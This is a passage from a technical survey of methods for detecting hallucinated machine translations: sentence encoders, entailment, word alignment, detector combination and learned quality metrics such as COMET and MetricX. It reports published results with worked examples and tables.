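Wu and colleagues used the features to choose training data instead. From 100,000 English-Chinese sentence pairs, they selected 20,000 good translations whose sources activated the features least. Further training on these pairs reduced the model's hallucination rate from 19.15% to 0.90%. Training on randomly chosen pairs reduced it to 3.62%, and training on the pairs with the highest COMET scores reduced it to 2.12%. This suggests that the model is likely to fail on sentences that activate the features weakly, but it does not show how often a detector that flagged such sentences would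 be correct.

Such a detector would also need to be prepared separately for each model family. Training Llama 8B on pairs selected with Gemma's features lowered its hallucination rate to 0.30%, which was no better than the 0.20% achieved with random pairs.

Other work trains a small classifier, called a probe, on an LLM's hidden states, the lists of numbers that it passes from layer to layer. *CrossHallu* (2026) trained probes on six LLMs in one language and tested them in another to see whether the signs of hallucination carry over. *MultiHaluDet* (2026) tracks hidden states through all of a model's layers and reports strong detection in a range of languages without separate training for each. This could help with languages that have no labelled hallucinations.

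*CrossHallu* tested its probes on question answering, and *MultiHaluDet* used translation only to create multilingual test material. A probe trained on answers to questions may learn to detect when the model lacks a fact. But a model that translates a sentence about opening windows into one about hotel staff may be able to translate every word in the original, so the probe could easily miss the error.

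## Detection by comparing the meaning of source and translation

A reader of German and English can see that "The staff were very friendly and helpful" does not translate a German sentence about opening windows, without knowing how the system produced it. Several detectors automate this comparison with a second neural network trained on text in many languages. They need only the source and the translation, so they can check the output of a commercial LLM that doesn't expose its probabilities or attention. They are less reliable if the second network handles one of the two languages poorly.

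### Sentences as points in a shared space

A cross-lingual sentence encoder is a network that turns a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, or vector. Its training gives sentences with the same meaning similar vectors, whatever their language. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine similarity between the source vector $u$ and the translation vector $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

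Real vectors contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the German sentence about windows has the vector (0.8, 0.6), a correct English translation has (0.6, 0.8), and the hallucinated sentence about staff has (−0.6, 0.8). Each vector has length 1, so the denominator is 1. The similarity is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the correct translation and −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 for the hallucination. A detector flags translations whose similarity is below a threshold.

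Encoders differ in how they learn these vectors. LaBSE learns by ranking. During training it sees a batch of sentence pairs, and for each source $x_i$ it has to pick out the true translation $y_i$ from all the translations in the batch. In outline, with $s$ for similarity, the training minimises

$$-\log \frac{e^{s(x_i,y_i)-m}}{e^{s(x_i,y_i)-m}+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{s(x_i,y_j)}}$$

The margin $m$ makes the task harder because the true translation has to score clearly higher than the other candidates. Most of the wrong candidates are good sentences about something else, much like fully detached hallucinations.

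LASER began as a translation network whose encoder compressed the source into one vector, from which the decoder wrote the translation. In LASER2, a later version, a newer encoder learns from an existing one, using an objective based on the cosine similarity between sentence vectors. SONAR, an encoder from Meta for about 200 languages, is also trained with a decoder that must write out the sentence's meaning from the vector.

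BLASER 2.0-QE predicts a human rating from the SONAR vectors of the source and the translation. According to *OTTAWA* (Huang, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2024), BLASER's developers tuned it on about 123,400 rated translations from 24 systems and 62 language pairs. Ratings run from 1 for unrelated sentences to 5 for fully equivalent ones. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* reversed this scale to get a hallucination score and collected the LLM translations that scored above a threshold. Its figures on oscillatory hallucinations therefore cover only those that BLASER detected.

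### Entailment in both directions

Similarity is symmetric, but a translation can fail in two directions, by adding claims or by dropping them. An entailment classifier tests each direction separately. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The room has a balcony with a view of the sea" entails "The room has a balcony", but not the reverse. In 2022, Dale and colleagues took a classifier fine-tuned on such judgments in 15 languages and multiplied its two probabilities:

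$$P(x \Rightarrow y) \times P(y \Rightarrow x)$$

If a translation adds a claim, the first probability should fall. If it drops the sea view, the first may stay at 0.95 while the second falls to 0.05, giving a product of about 0.05. The product alone therefore can't distinguish hallucinations from omissions, though the two probabilities considered separately might. In the experiments, this detector flagged a large share of the incomplete translations.

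### Results for German and English

Dale and colleagues tested these methods on the German-English collection of 3,415 translations. ROC AUC is again multiplied by 100.

| Detector | ROC AUC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all | ROC AUC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 91.7 | 25.9% | 98.5 | 70.3% |
| Two-way entailment | 90.9 | 24.1% | 98.7 | 60.4% |
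| LASER2 | 79.4 | 14.4% | 91.2 | 20.8% |

LaBSE and entailment detect hallucinations of all types with nearly twice the precision of sequence log-probability (13.9%), but about three in four of the translations they flag are not hallucinations. On fully detached hallucinations, they do about as well as source contribution, the best of the methods that use the translation model's internals. Most of their advantage comes from oscillatory and strongly detached hallucinations, which are harder to detect.

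LASER2 also compares sentence vectors, but it did worse than log-probability. Dale and colleagues attribute the gap to the training objectives, since LaBSE is trained to rank better translations above worse ones. The scores fit this explanation. LaBSE was the only detector that clearly separated full hallucinations, partial hallucinations and all other translations. LASER2's typical scores for these groups were in the right order, but the groups overlapped so much that many of the translations it flagged were correct.

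The explanation is plausible but untested, because LaBSE and LASER2 also differ in architecture and training data, and nobody in this comparison trained the same network with each objective. The entailment classifier also did nearly as well as LaBSE without training on a ranking task. But its scores bunched near 0 and 1 because it had learned a yes-or-no decision. Such scores separate fully detached hallucinations from correct translations well, but they barely distinguish the degrees of severity in between.

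### How the ranking changed in other languages

Dale and colleagues used HalOmi, the collection with 18 translation directions, to check these results beyond German and English. HalOmi's hallucinations are graded, so they used a version of ROC AUC that measures how often, across all pairs of translations with different grades, the detector ranks the worse one as more suspicious. With only two grades, this is the ordinary ROC AUC.

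They also reversed the source-contribution measure, so that it averages how much the model used each source word in writing the translation. This should reveal words that the model skipped. Huang and colleagues give average scores for both versions and for other detectors:

| Detector | High-resource (10 directions) | Low-resource (6) | Spanish–Yoruba (2) | All 18 | Omissions, all 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
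| Log-probability | 88 | 70 | 60 | 79 | 56 |
| Source contribution | 78 | 71 | 66 | 75 | 48 |
| Use of each source word | 59 | 57 | 49 | 57 | 77 |
| Attention compared by optimal transport | 53 | 56 | 49 | 53 | 70 |
| LaBSE | 89 | 66 | 61 | 78 | 72 |
| BLASER 2.0-QE | 89 | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 |

LaBSE's large lead over log-probability disappeared on average. In the German-to-English direction alone it still led, by 95 to 90, so the earlier result held beyond one dataset but not for every language. The optimal transport method, which had beaten log-probability on the older collection, did little better than guessing. Dale and colleagues noticed that most of the translation model's attention heads put about 75% of their attention on the end-of-source token, but excluding this token hardly helped.

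Entailment dropped the most, averaging 67 overall and falling close to chance in the low-resource directions. This is expected, since its 15 training languages did not include Kashmiri, Manipuri or Yoruba. Dale and colleagues concluded that for such languages, signals from inside the translation model are generally safer than outside networks. That is clearly true of entailment, but LaBSE was only four or five points behind the internal signals, and BLASER, also an outside network, was well ahead of them. Which languages the outside network covers probably matters more than whether the detector uses internal signals.

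Scores also vary widely around these averages from one translation direction to another. Source contribution scored 97 from English to German but 36 from English to Russian, which is worse than guessing. LaBSE scored 80 from English to Manipuri but 56 in the opposite direction. Some of these differences are surely noise, because there are so few examples per direction.

Some English-Spanish examples that Dale and colleagues picked out show why no threshold on LaBSE similarity separates all the good translations from the bad:

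| Source | Translation | LaBSE similarity | Annotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Kemet." | "Kemet." | 1.00 | Correct |
| "Former U.S. Speaker of the House…" | Adds *de Representantes* | 0.96 | Hallucinated words |
| "Bye," | "Hasta luego, amigo." | 0.63 | Hallucinated word |
| ":::Jeez." | "Dios mío." | 0.48 | Correct |
| A date and time | A sentence about a social security bill | 0.09 | Hallucination |

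"Jeez" can mean many things, and its good translation scores lower than the translation with an invented friend. Log-probability fails on different examples. The correct "Kemet" scored worse on it than the sentence about social security, presumably because "Kemet" is a rare word standing alone.

BLASER 2.0-QE then became the leading detector. Benkirane, Gongas and Pelles (2024) found in *Machine Translation Hallucination Detection for Low and High Resource Languages* that LLMs used as judges could outperform the previous best method by a clear margin in high-resource languages, but only slightly in low-resource ones.

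Newer encoders cover more languages. *Omnilingual SONAR* (Janeiro, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) extended an embedding space from 200 languages to more than 4,200 language varieties. A frozen teacher network encodes a sentence in a language it already supports, and a student network learns to give the sentence's translation in a new language nearly the same vector. On Bible text in 1,560 languages, the error rate in finding the matching translation was a fifteenth of the previous best.

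Janeiro and colleagues also made the encoder more sensitive to small changes of meaning. The wrong candidates usually used to train LaBSE are easy to reject because they are about something else, so they had an LLM write sentences that were close to the correct one but differed in meaning. For "It was carrying a special mission unit", these included "It was not carrying a special mission unit" and "It was carrying 12 special mission units". The encoder is trained to place such sentences further from the true translation. LaBSE's developers had tried hard examples of this general kind without success.

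*Omnilingual MT* (2026) builds a new quality estimator, BLASER 3, on these vectors, on the grounds that leading estimators were trained on only a handful of translation directions and generalise poorly to languages outside their training data. Both changes should help with hallucinations, but the encoder's own tests were on matching, classification and translation. A test like HalOmi could show whether the encoder separates hallucinations from ordinary errors in Kashmiri or Manipuri.

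### Using SONAR to compare distilled models

Researchers also use sentence similarity to compare whole systems. In *Multi-Hypothesis Distillation of Multilingual Neural Translation Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Galiano-Jiménez, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2025) trained small models on translations produced by versions of Meta's NLLB-200, a process called distillation. Some of the small models learned from one translation of each source sentence and others from ten. More varied training text might make a model more fluent without making it more faithful, so the team wanted to know which group hallucinated more.

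They computed the cosine similarity between the SONAR vectors of each output and its reference. To see where hallucinations would fall, they shuffled the references and compared each one with the reference for a different sentence. These mismatched pairs had similarities near zero. In most of the seven translation directions, models trained on several translations produced fewer outputs with similarities that low. The exception was English to Bambara, which the large model translated poorly, and where training on ten translations chosen by beam search led to more suspicious output than training on one.

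This method needs references, and its evidence is indirect. Galiano-Jiménez and colleagues compared the shapes of the distributions rather than having people count the hallucinations. A shuffled reference imitates a fully detached translation well, but a strongly detached one, such as a hotel description that keeps the city from the source, would probably score well above zero. The result reasonably supports a difference in severe failures but provides little evidence about milder ones.

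### Combining detectors

Detectors that fail on different translations may work better in combination. Quality estimation with CometKiwi finds repetition easily, while sentence similarity and source contribution are better suited to finding text detached from the source. In *Enhanced Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation through Simple Detector Aggregation*, Himmi, Staerman and colleagues (2024) combined these detectors using STARE, a method that needs no labelled examples.

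The obstacle is that the scores have different scales. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, while a log-probability can be any negative number. STARE therefore looks at the scores that each detector $k$ gives to a reference collection of translations, and rescales the score $s_k$ of a new translation:

$$w_k = \frac{s_k - \min s_k}{\max s_k - \min s_k}$$

STARE rescales each detector's score using that detector's minimum and maximum over a collection of translations, so a score halfway between them becomes 0.5. It then adds up the detectors' scores, using the rescaled values as weights. About 1,000 unlabelled translations were enough to set the scales, and adding more brought little improvement.

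| Detectors, German-English collection | ROC AUC | False alarms at 90% recall |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE alone | 91.7 | 26.9% |
| LaBSE and CometKiwi | 93.3 | 20.7% |
| These two, source contribution and optimal transport | 94.5 | 13.7% |
| All six detectors | 94.1 | 17.1% |

Using all six detectors instead of LaBSE alone cuts false alarms from about 840 to 530. Leaving out two of the six reduces them further, but Himmi and colleagues found the best subsets by checking them against the labels, so a developer choosing in advance might not do as well. The pair in the second row is the practical choice for output from a closed system, because neither detector needs access to the translation model.

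On HalOmi, combining seven detectors raised the ROC AUC from 88.8 for LaBSE alone to 91.2 and lowered the false-alarm rate from 35.0% to 28.9%. Log-probability, which takes the least compute of the seven, had the same false-alarm rate by itself, so the other six detectors added nothing at that threshold. Combining LaBSE and log-probability did slightly better, at 27.5%. Combining only the three internal detectors gave a ROC AUC of 89.9, a little above LaBSE's, without running a second network.

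This test left out BLASER and covered the ten high-resource directions, where the individual detectors already work fairly well. Himmi and colleagues also say it included more than 3,000 translations, about twice as many as HalOmi's natural set contains for those directions. They may have included the translations that Dale and colleagues produced by weakening the model, and doing so would favour source contribution. It is still unclear whether combining detectors helps for low-resource languages, where a better detector would be most useful.

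### Matching individual words

A single score for a sentence doesn't show a reviewer where the problem is. Word alignment can help locate it by pairing each word of the translation with the source word it translates. Words in the translation that have no match in the source may be hallucinated, and source words that have no match in the translation may have been omitted.

Modern aligners compare vectors for individual words. They compute a distance for each possible pair, usually one minus the cosine similarity, and look for the set of matches with the smallest total distance. However, most aligners assume a sound translation. If "cat" has been translated as "dog", an ordinary aligner will probably match the two because "dog" is the closest word available. Standard optimal transport, which spreads each word's weight over the words of the other sentence, even requires every word to be matched.

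OTTAWA, the method of Huang and colleagues, adds an artificial null word to the source so that unsupported words in the translation can be matched to it. The null word is equally far from every translated word, normally at the median of all the distances between source and translated words. Each translated word must still distribute all its weight among the source words and the null word, but the null word can accept any number of matches.

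Suppose a source has two words and its translation has three, with these costs:

| | Translated word 1 | Translated word 2 | Translated word 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source word 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Source word 2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Null word | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The median of the six real costs is 0.75. The first two translated words are matched to the source words at costs of 0.2 and 0.3. The third is closer to the null word than to either source word, so it is left unsupported. OTTAWA repeats the procedure in the other direction and keeps only the matches found both times. Its hallucination score combines the share of unmatched words with the weight assigned to the null word.

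With LaBSE's word vectors, OTTAWA scored 79 for hallucinations on HalOmi, against 72 for standard optimal transport and 51 for SimAlign, a popular aligner. For omissions, OTTAWA and standard optimal transport both scored 79. Huang and colleagues explain that many of HalOmi's omissions are translations that stop early. The words that are present still have correct counterparts in the source, so an ordinary aligner can identify which source words are left over.

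OTTAWA detected sentence-level hallucinations only slightly better than plain LaBSE similarity, which scored 78. It improved more on detecting omissions, where LaBSE scored 72, and on telling the two problems apart. A low LaBSE similarity can result from either problem, while OTTAWA's separate scores usually identified the right one. In low-resource languages, OTTAWA scored only 67 for hallucinations, 12 points below BLASER, because its matches depend on LaBSE vectors, which are weak for those languages.

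Finding the individual hallucinated words is harder. OTTAWA scored 70 on this task, the same as the translation model's log-probability for each word, while source contribution reached 78. At the sentence level on HalOmi, by contrast, log-probability had beaten source contribution. Dale and colleagues found that log-probability tends to flag the beginnings of words and sentences, where a model has many options, while source contribution tends to flag word endings, which the preceding letters already determine. Combining the two improved detection. Unlike OTTAWA, both methods need access to the translation model.

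### Searching for unaligned chunks

Vasileva and Sim built a simpler alignment detector, CheckAlign, for the small additions that LLMs make. Early trials had convinced them that LaBSE was too coarse for an extra phrase on the right subject, which fits its score of 0.96 for the Spanish translation that added *de Representantes*. CheckAlign works in three steps:

1. An existing aligner, AwesomeAlign, matches the words of the source and the translation.
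2. The program goes through the translation from left to right and marks each word without a match.
3. It reports an overgeneration if it finds at least $n$ unmatched words in a row.

They set $n$ to 2 because flagging every unmatched word raised too many false alarms. For comparison, they took their company's quality estimator, already trained on about 850,000 translations in 29 language pairs, and trained it further on artificial overgenerations in 13 of those pairs. Precision is omitted below for sets that contain no sound translations, since every alarm on them is correct.

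| Test set | Overgenerations | Estimator: recall / precision | CheckAlign: recall / precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMT24 competition | 54 of 4,901 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 1.00 / 0.89 |
| LLM development output | 239 of 955 | 0.54 / 0.98 | 0.34 / 0.20 |
| Automatic post-editing | 22 of 44 | 0.36 / 1.00 | 0.95 / 0.95 |
| Artificial introductions | 695 of 695 | 0.22 / – | 1.00 / – |
| German-English hallucinations | 380 of 380 | 0.25 / – | 0.61 / – |
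| Small additions | 22 of 197 | 0.18 / 1.00 | 0.77 / 0.22 |

CheckAlign found every artificial introduction such as "Sure! Here is a possible translation", because those words have no counterpart in the source. The estimator missed most of them, perhaps because a good translation followed. The competition results are almost as strong, but most of the overgenerations in that set are refusals and explanations, and human evaluators had given all its sound translations perfect ratings.

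CheckAlign missed 39% of the German-English hallucinations, which is more surprising because many of them have nothing to do with their source. Some of the misses were very short outputs like "Brussels", which can't contain two unmatched words. Others probably occurred because an ordinary aligner matches even words that have no counterpart, a problem Huang and colleagues identified. An aligner with a null word might help CheckAlign catch more of these hallucinations, but neither group tested this.

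On the LLM development output, CheckAlign flagged 44% of the sound translations. Flagging a translation if either CheckAlign or the estimator flagged it raised recall on that output to 0.75, but precision was only 0.36. On the small additions, the combination did no better than CheckAlign alone, so the estimator found nothing that CheckAlign had missed.

### North Korea and New South Wales

On the set of small additions, CheckAlign found 17 of the 22 and raised 59 false alarms, so 17 of its 76 alarms were correct. The estimator found 4 and raised no false alarms. A reviewer who wants to avoid false alarms would prefer the estimator, but would miss 18 of the 22 additions.

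According to Vasileva and Sim, the five additions that CheckAlign missed were each one word long, such as "breathtaking" added to describe a sea view. But one of their examples describes a large colour screen as *grande e luminoso*, "large and bright", which adds two words. The aligner must have found a match for at least one of them, so even the two-word rule depends on whether the aligner matches words like "and".

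CheckAlign wrongly flags a third of the sound translations in the set. Additions are also unusually common there, at 11%. If they occurred in 1% of translations and CheckAlign's error rates stayed the same, only about one alarm in 44 would be correct.

Good translators often make things explicit, which may explain the false alarms. When a newer LLM translated "NSW government architect" into Italian, it wrote out *New South Wales*, and CheckAlign flagged the words *del New South*, apparently because the aligner had matched "NSW" with *Wales* alone. CheckAlign also raised false alarms when "Biden's DOJ" became *il Dipartimento di Giustizia di Biden* and when a hospital's "A&E" became *pronto soccorso*, the ordinary Italian term for an emergency room. All three translations help Italian readers without adding any new claim.

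These examples come from a separate set of translations, however. Only 3 of the 59 false alarms on the small-additions set were explicitation, so recognising it perfectly would raise precision only from 22% (17 of 76) to 23% (17 of 73).

In the remaining cases, Vasileva and Sim found it hard to distinguish faulty alignment from ordinary freedom of phrasing. For example, one English advertisement read "kids get 56 dinosaur-themed pieces", and the Italian version translated "get" as *avranno a disposizione*, "will have at their disposal". The translation is accurate, but the aligner failed to connect the whole phrase with the verb, even though Vasileva and Sim had trained it specifically on English and Italian. Better matching of one word to several would therefore remove more false alarms than a better theory of explicitation. Huang and colleagues also leave such matches to future work.

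Better alignment would still not settle how to classify the Dutch sentence about North Korea's missile program. An aligner could reasonably match "its" in the English source with *van Noord-Korea* ("of North Korea"), and CheckAlign would then not flag the translation. If the aligner left the Dutch words unmatched, they would look just like *del New South*, which is also a short run of words naming a place.

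A dictionary of abbreviations could confirm the standard expansion of "NSW", but "its" could refer to any country. Vasileva and Sim plan to collect alarms that human reviewers have rejected and use them to train a model to tell fabrications from legitimate expansions and alignment errors. The model would also need the surrounding text to judge a case like "its".

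## Detection with learned quality metrics and language-model judges

Many developers already run a learned metric such as COMET to compare translation systems, so using its scores to find hallucinations would take little extra work. But in 2022, the leading metric that works without references failed to detect hallucinations such as a sentence about hotel staff that should have been about windows, even though such errors should be easy to detect for a metric that can tell a good translation from a mediocre one. Some developers have since changed how they train their metrics.

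### How a metric turns text into a score

COMET uses XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual encoder, to turn each token into a vector. It then pools the token vectors into one vector each for the source, the translation and the reference (*Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task*, 2020). A small neural network computes the score from these vectors. COMET-QE leaves out the reference. *The Inside Story* (2023) contrasts COMET with UniTE, a metric that encodes the texts together, so the network can relate individual words of the translation to words of the source. CometKiwi also encodes the source and the translation together.

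In Google's *MetricX-24*, Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also avoided separate vectors by joining the source, translation and reference into one text, with a label before each part. They trained mT5, a multilingual language model with 13 billion parameters, to output a penalty between 0 (perfect) and 25. Their main version, the hybrid, works with or without a reference.

None of these designs forces the network to compare the translation with the source. LaBSE's cosine similarity depends equally on both sentences, but a trained network can give the source very little weight if the translation alone predicts the human ratings well enough.

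Most of the ratings come from the annual WMT competition, and they are of three main kinds:

| Rating | How people give it | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Direct assessment (DA) | Raters, mostly non-experts, score the translation as a whole | 0 to 100 |
| MQM | Professional translators mark each error, usually 1 point if minor and 5 if major | 0 to 25, lower is better |
| ESA | Expert raters mark the errors, then give an overall score | 0 to 100 |

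A translation with one major and two minor errors therefore has an MQM score of 7. DA ratings cover nearly 50 language pairs, but MQM ratings cover only a few because they take much longer to collect. In *COMET*, Rei, Stewart and colleagues trained their first models on DA, MQM and the amount of editing a person must do to correct the translation.

MetricX-24 learns by minimising the average squared difference between its score $\hat{s}_i$ and the human score $s_i$ over $N$ translations:

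$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (\hat{s}_i - s_i)^2$$

If raters gave a hallucination the worst score, 25, and the metric predicted 5, the squared error would be 400. A prediction off by two points would have a squared error of 4. One badly misjudged hallucination can therefore change the network a lot, but only if the training data contain hallucinations.

### What COMET-QE missed

Guerreiro and colleagues found that COMET-QE missed almost all the fully detached hallucinations in their German-English collection. Dale and colleagues give scores for the same data, with ROC AUC multiplied by 100:

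| Metric | Needs a reference | ROC AUC, all hallucinations | Precision at 90% recall, all | ROC AUC, fully detached | Precision at 90% recall, fully detached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMET-QE | No | 70.2 | 14.2% | 66.1 | 6.0% |
| COMET | Yes | 83.4 | 19.2% | 87.7 | 12.6% |
| chrF | Yes | 75.4 | 14.4% | 89.6 | 16.6% |

Fully detached hallucinations make up about 3.5% of the collection, so a detector that flagged everything would have a precision of 3.5%. COMET-QE's precision of 6.0% is not much better. To catch nine in ten of these hallucinations, COMET-QE would have to flag nearly 1,800 translations, about half the collection, while LaBSE would have to flag about 150.

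A reference translation helps, though less than one might expect. COMET was worse than chrF at detecting output fully detached from the source, probably because chrF measures text overlap with the reference, and a hallucinated sentence about friendly staff shares little wording with a reference about windows.

COMET-QE found less severe errors about as well as COMET did, and it matched COMET on oscillatory hallucinations, where COMET was the best detector in the study. Most of the translations it flagged were wrong but were not hallucinations. Dale and colleagues plotted the scores and found that neither COMET nor COMET-QE separated hallucinations from less severe errors.

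The contrast between loops and fluent hallucinations suggests that COMET-QE was mostly scoring how good the English was. The looping sentence about aporia is bad English, while the staff sentence reads well.

Later evidence supports this reading. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports results for Sentinel-cand, a deliberately handicapped metric that takes only the translation as input. Its average agreement with human ratings across 14 language pairs was 0.533, compared with 0.505 for CometKiwi, which also takes the source. Sentinel-cand cannot recognise a translation that is fully detached from its source, so a metric can agree fairly well with human raters and still be useless for finding such translations.

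This weakness also affects detectors that also require a low quality score, as Raunak and colleagues' rules did. When Guerreiro and colleagues kept only the translations that were flagged by sequence log-probability and also scored low by COMET-QE, they lost nearly 80% of the hallucinations that log-probability had found. Requiring a low score is sensible in principle, but it needs a metric that ranks terrible translations correctly.

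### Too few terrible translations

Guerreiro and colleagues repeat the explanation, from earlier work, that quality estimation models are trained on data with few very bad translations. Teams enter their best systems in WMT, so raters mostly see usable output. A metric trained on those ratings must extrapolate to score far worse translations.

In *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*, Zouhar, Chen and colleagues (2024) retrained COMET without the lowest quarter of the English-German ratings in its training data. Its average score for the same English-German test translations rose from 0.770 to 0.790. The effect is small and concerns ordinary translations, but it is in the direction the explanation predicts.

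Juraska and colleagues offer a more direct test, because they added terrible translations to the training data on purpose. They modified existing WMT examples to create seven categories:

| Category | How they built the example | MQM label |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | An empty string | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words of the target language, about as many as in the reference | 25 |
| Fluent but unrelated | A reference for some other source, of similar length | 25 |
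| Undertranslation | A translation with one sentence removed or, if it had only one, with 20% to 80% of its words cut from the end | 5 to 25 |
| Duplication | A translation written twice in a row | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | A reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Matching the reference | The reference itself | 0 |

In one unrelated example, the German source says that twice as many students can now be trained as before, and the supposed translation is "She booked a return flight and went home the next day." This is a close imitation of the staff sentence. The last category instead teaches the metric to give good scores to perfect translations.

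The training data included about one artificial example per category for every 100 ordinary examples in the first stage and one for every 5,000 in the second. Juraska and colleagues eventually left out the duplication examples because the metric learned to recognise duplicates without them.

The test set paired new examples, built in the same way, with the original translation or the reference. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the metric scores the undamaged text better, so guessing would reach about 50%. MetricX-23, the previous version, was trained on only two kinds of artificial example, empty translations and ones that matched the reference.

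| Category | MetricX-23, with reference | MetricX-24 hybrid, with reference | MetricX-23, no reference | MetricX-24 hybrid, no reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 100.0% | 97.3% | 100.0% | 93.7% |
| Gibberish | 100.0% | 99.7% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 88.1% | 98.7% | 96.4% | 99.4% |
| Undertranslation | 57.8% | 96.3% | 63.3% | 97.3% |
| Duplication | 38.1% | 99.4% | 88.3% | 98.1% |
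| Missing punctuation | 66.0% | 82.4% | 69.9% | 69.3% |
| Matching the reference | 94.0% | 75.1% | 63.0% | 64.1% |

The figures without a reference matter most for detection, since a live translation service has no reference translations. They show a large gain on undertranslation but a much smaller one on unrelated text, because the older metric already ranked 96.4% of those pairs correctly. The reference-based MetricX-23 did not take the source as input, which may partly explain why it did worse there.

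The low figures in the last row are not necessarily failures, because that category requires the metric to score a human reference higher than a machine translation, and the machine translation is sometimes better.

The two versions differ in several ways, so this comparison alone doesn't show what the artificial examples contributed. Juraska and colleagues therefore also trained the hybrid with and without them. They separately varied whether the second stage of training included DA ratings as well as MQM ratings. Without a reference, the results were as follows:

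| Added to the MQM ratings | Empty | Unrelated | Undertranslation | Duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 69.9% | 82.4% | 81.3% | 63.0% |
| DA ratings | 66.1% | 95.3% | 93.5% | 97.9% |
| Artificial examples | 93.6% | 99.3% | 96.5% | 84.4% |
| Both | 93.7% | 99.4% | 97.3% | 98.1% |

Artificial examples cut the errors on unrelated text from 17.6% to 0.7%, which strongly suggests that such examples had been missing. But real DA ratings, which included no artificial failures, removed almost three quarters of the errors. They cover more than 40 additional language pairs and may include more poor translations. The duplication score with references also rose from 38.1% to 99.4%, although the training data contained no artificial duplicates.

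The explanation therefore accounts for only part of what happened to COMET-QE. MetricX-23 did well at ranking unrelated text without training on artificial examples of it. Differences in size and design between the two metrics probably matter too, and Juraska and colleagues did not run COMET-QE on their pairs. They also trained each model only once, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance.

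### Why ranking pairs is easier than raising alarms

The 99.4% accuracy on fluent hallucinations comes from a test that compares two translations of the same source. It does not show that detection is solved, because a detector has only one translation and must determine whether its score is bad enough to flag.

Suppose a metric gives a good translation of an easy sentence a penalty of 2 and an unrelated translation a penalty of 9. For a difficult legal sentence, the penalties are 11 and 20. The metric ranks both pairs correctly, so its ranking accuracy is 100%. But to catch both unrelated translations, a developer has to flag every penalty of 9 or more, which also flags the good translation of the legal sentence.

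Zouhar and colleagues found that COMET's scores vary with the source even when the output is the same. When they gave it empty translations of many different sources, the scores were spread over a wide range. They also found that average human ratings in the WMT data run from 0.51 for German to Czech to 0.91 for Hindi to Bengali, on a scale from 0 to 1. A metric trained on those ratings may learn to give some language pairs lower scores, so a threshold chosen for one pair may not suit another.

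The artificial failures are also tidier than real ones. An unrelated reference imitates full detachment but not strong detachment. A whole translation written twice does not closely resemble the output of a model that repeats one character until the software stops it. Undertranslation is probably the most realistic category, because real models often stop early.

Vasileva and Sim also trained an estimator on artificial failures, and it found only a quarter of the German-English hallucinations. MetricX-24 may well do better, since it is a different metric with different artificial data, but its test examples come from the same recipes as its training examples, so they can't show whether it does.

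### Empty lines, wrong languages and copied sources

COMET and CometKiwi normally give scores between 0 and 1. A human rater would give an empty translation a score of 0. Zouhar and colleagues tested how the two metrics score empty translations, using a commercial system's translations from the 2023 WMT competition. For comparison, they also scored fluent human sentences unrelated to the source, and the same sentences with the words in random order.

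| Output | COMET, English-German | COMET, German-English | CometKiwi, English-German | CometKiwi, German-English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real translations | 0.837 | 0.855 | 0.800 | 0.794 |
| Empty lines | 0.335 | 0.353 | 0.315 | 0.537 |
| Unrelated sentences | 0.373 | 0.334 | 0.333 | 0.447 |
| Unrelated, words shuffled | 0.244 | 0.264 | 0.232 | 0.307 |

Shuffling the words of an unrelated sentence lowers every score in the table, although the sentence was no more accurate before shuffling. Both metrics therefore reward fluency even when the meaning is entirely wrong. Still, real output scores far higher than unrelated output, and CometKiwi should detect many random unrelated sentences.

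Average scores don't show how often CometKiwi rates an empty line above a real translation. From German to English, it scored 8 of 550 real translations (1.5%) below an empty line for the same source. In most other directions the proportion was about a quarter of a percent or less. Some of those translations may have been terrible, but a user would rarely prefer no translation at all.

Learned metrics can also give high scores to output in the wrong language. For English sources that should have been translated into Russian, COMET gave Russian translations an average of 0.853 and Ukrainian translations 0.797. Chinese translations scored 0.536, still above the 0.463 for unrelated Russian sentences. These scores make some sense if the metric measures meaning, since a good Ukrainian translation preserves it, but that translation is a complete failure for a customer who ordered Russian. CometKiwi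 has even less information for detecting this error, because its input doesn't indicate which language the user wanted.

The same gap lets untranslated text through. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) reports that COMET-QE gave a plain copy of the source 0.126 on WMT data, slightly more than the 0.114 it gave to good translations. On a set of TED talks, the copy won again, by 0.073 to 0.062. COMET, which has the reference for comparison, gave the copy −0.079 and the good translations 0.531. (These older versions can give negative scores.)

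Zouhar and colleagues recommend handling such output with rules that give a score of 0 to empty lines and to text that a language identifier assigns to an unexpected language. They also suggest checking with a string-based metric such as chrF when references are available. These checks need far less computation than learned metrics do, so it makes sense to run them first and use a learned metric only on the translations that pass.

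### Texts that score well for any source

A developer can also train a translation system to score well on a metric, and the system may then learn to exploit the metric's mistakes. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) first trained systems in the ordinary way. They then continued with minimum risk training, the method that had reduced hallucinations for Wang and Sennrich, using different metrics as the measure of error.

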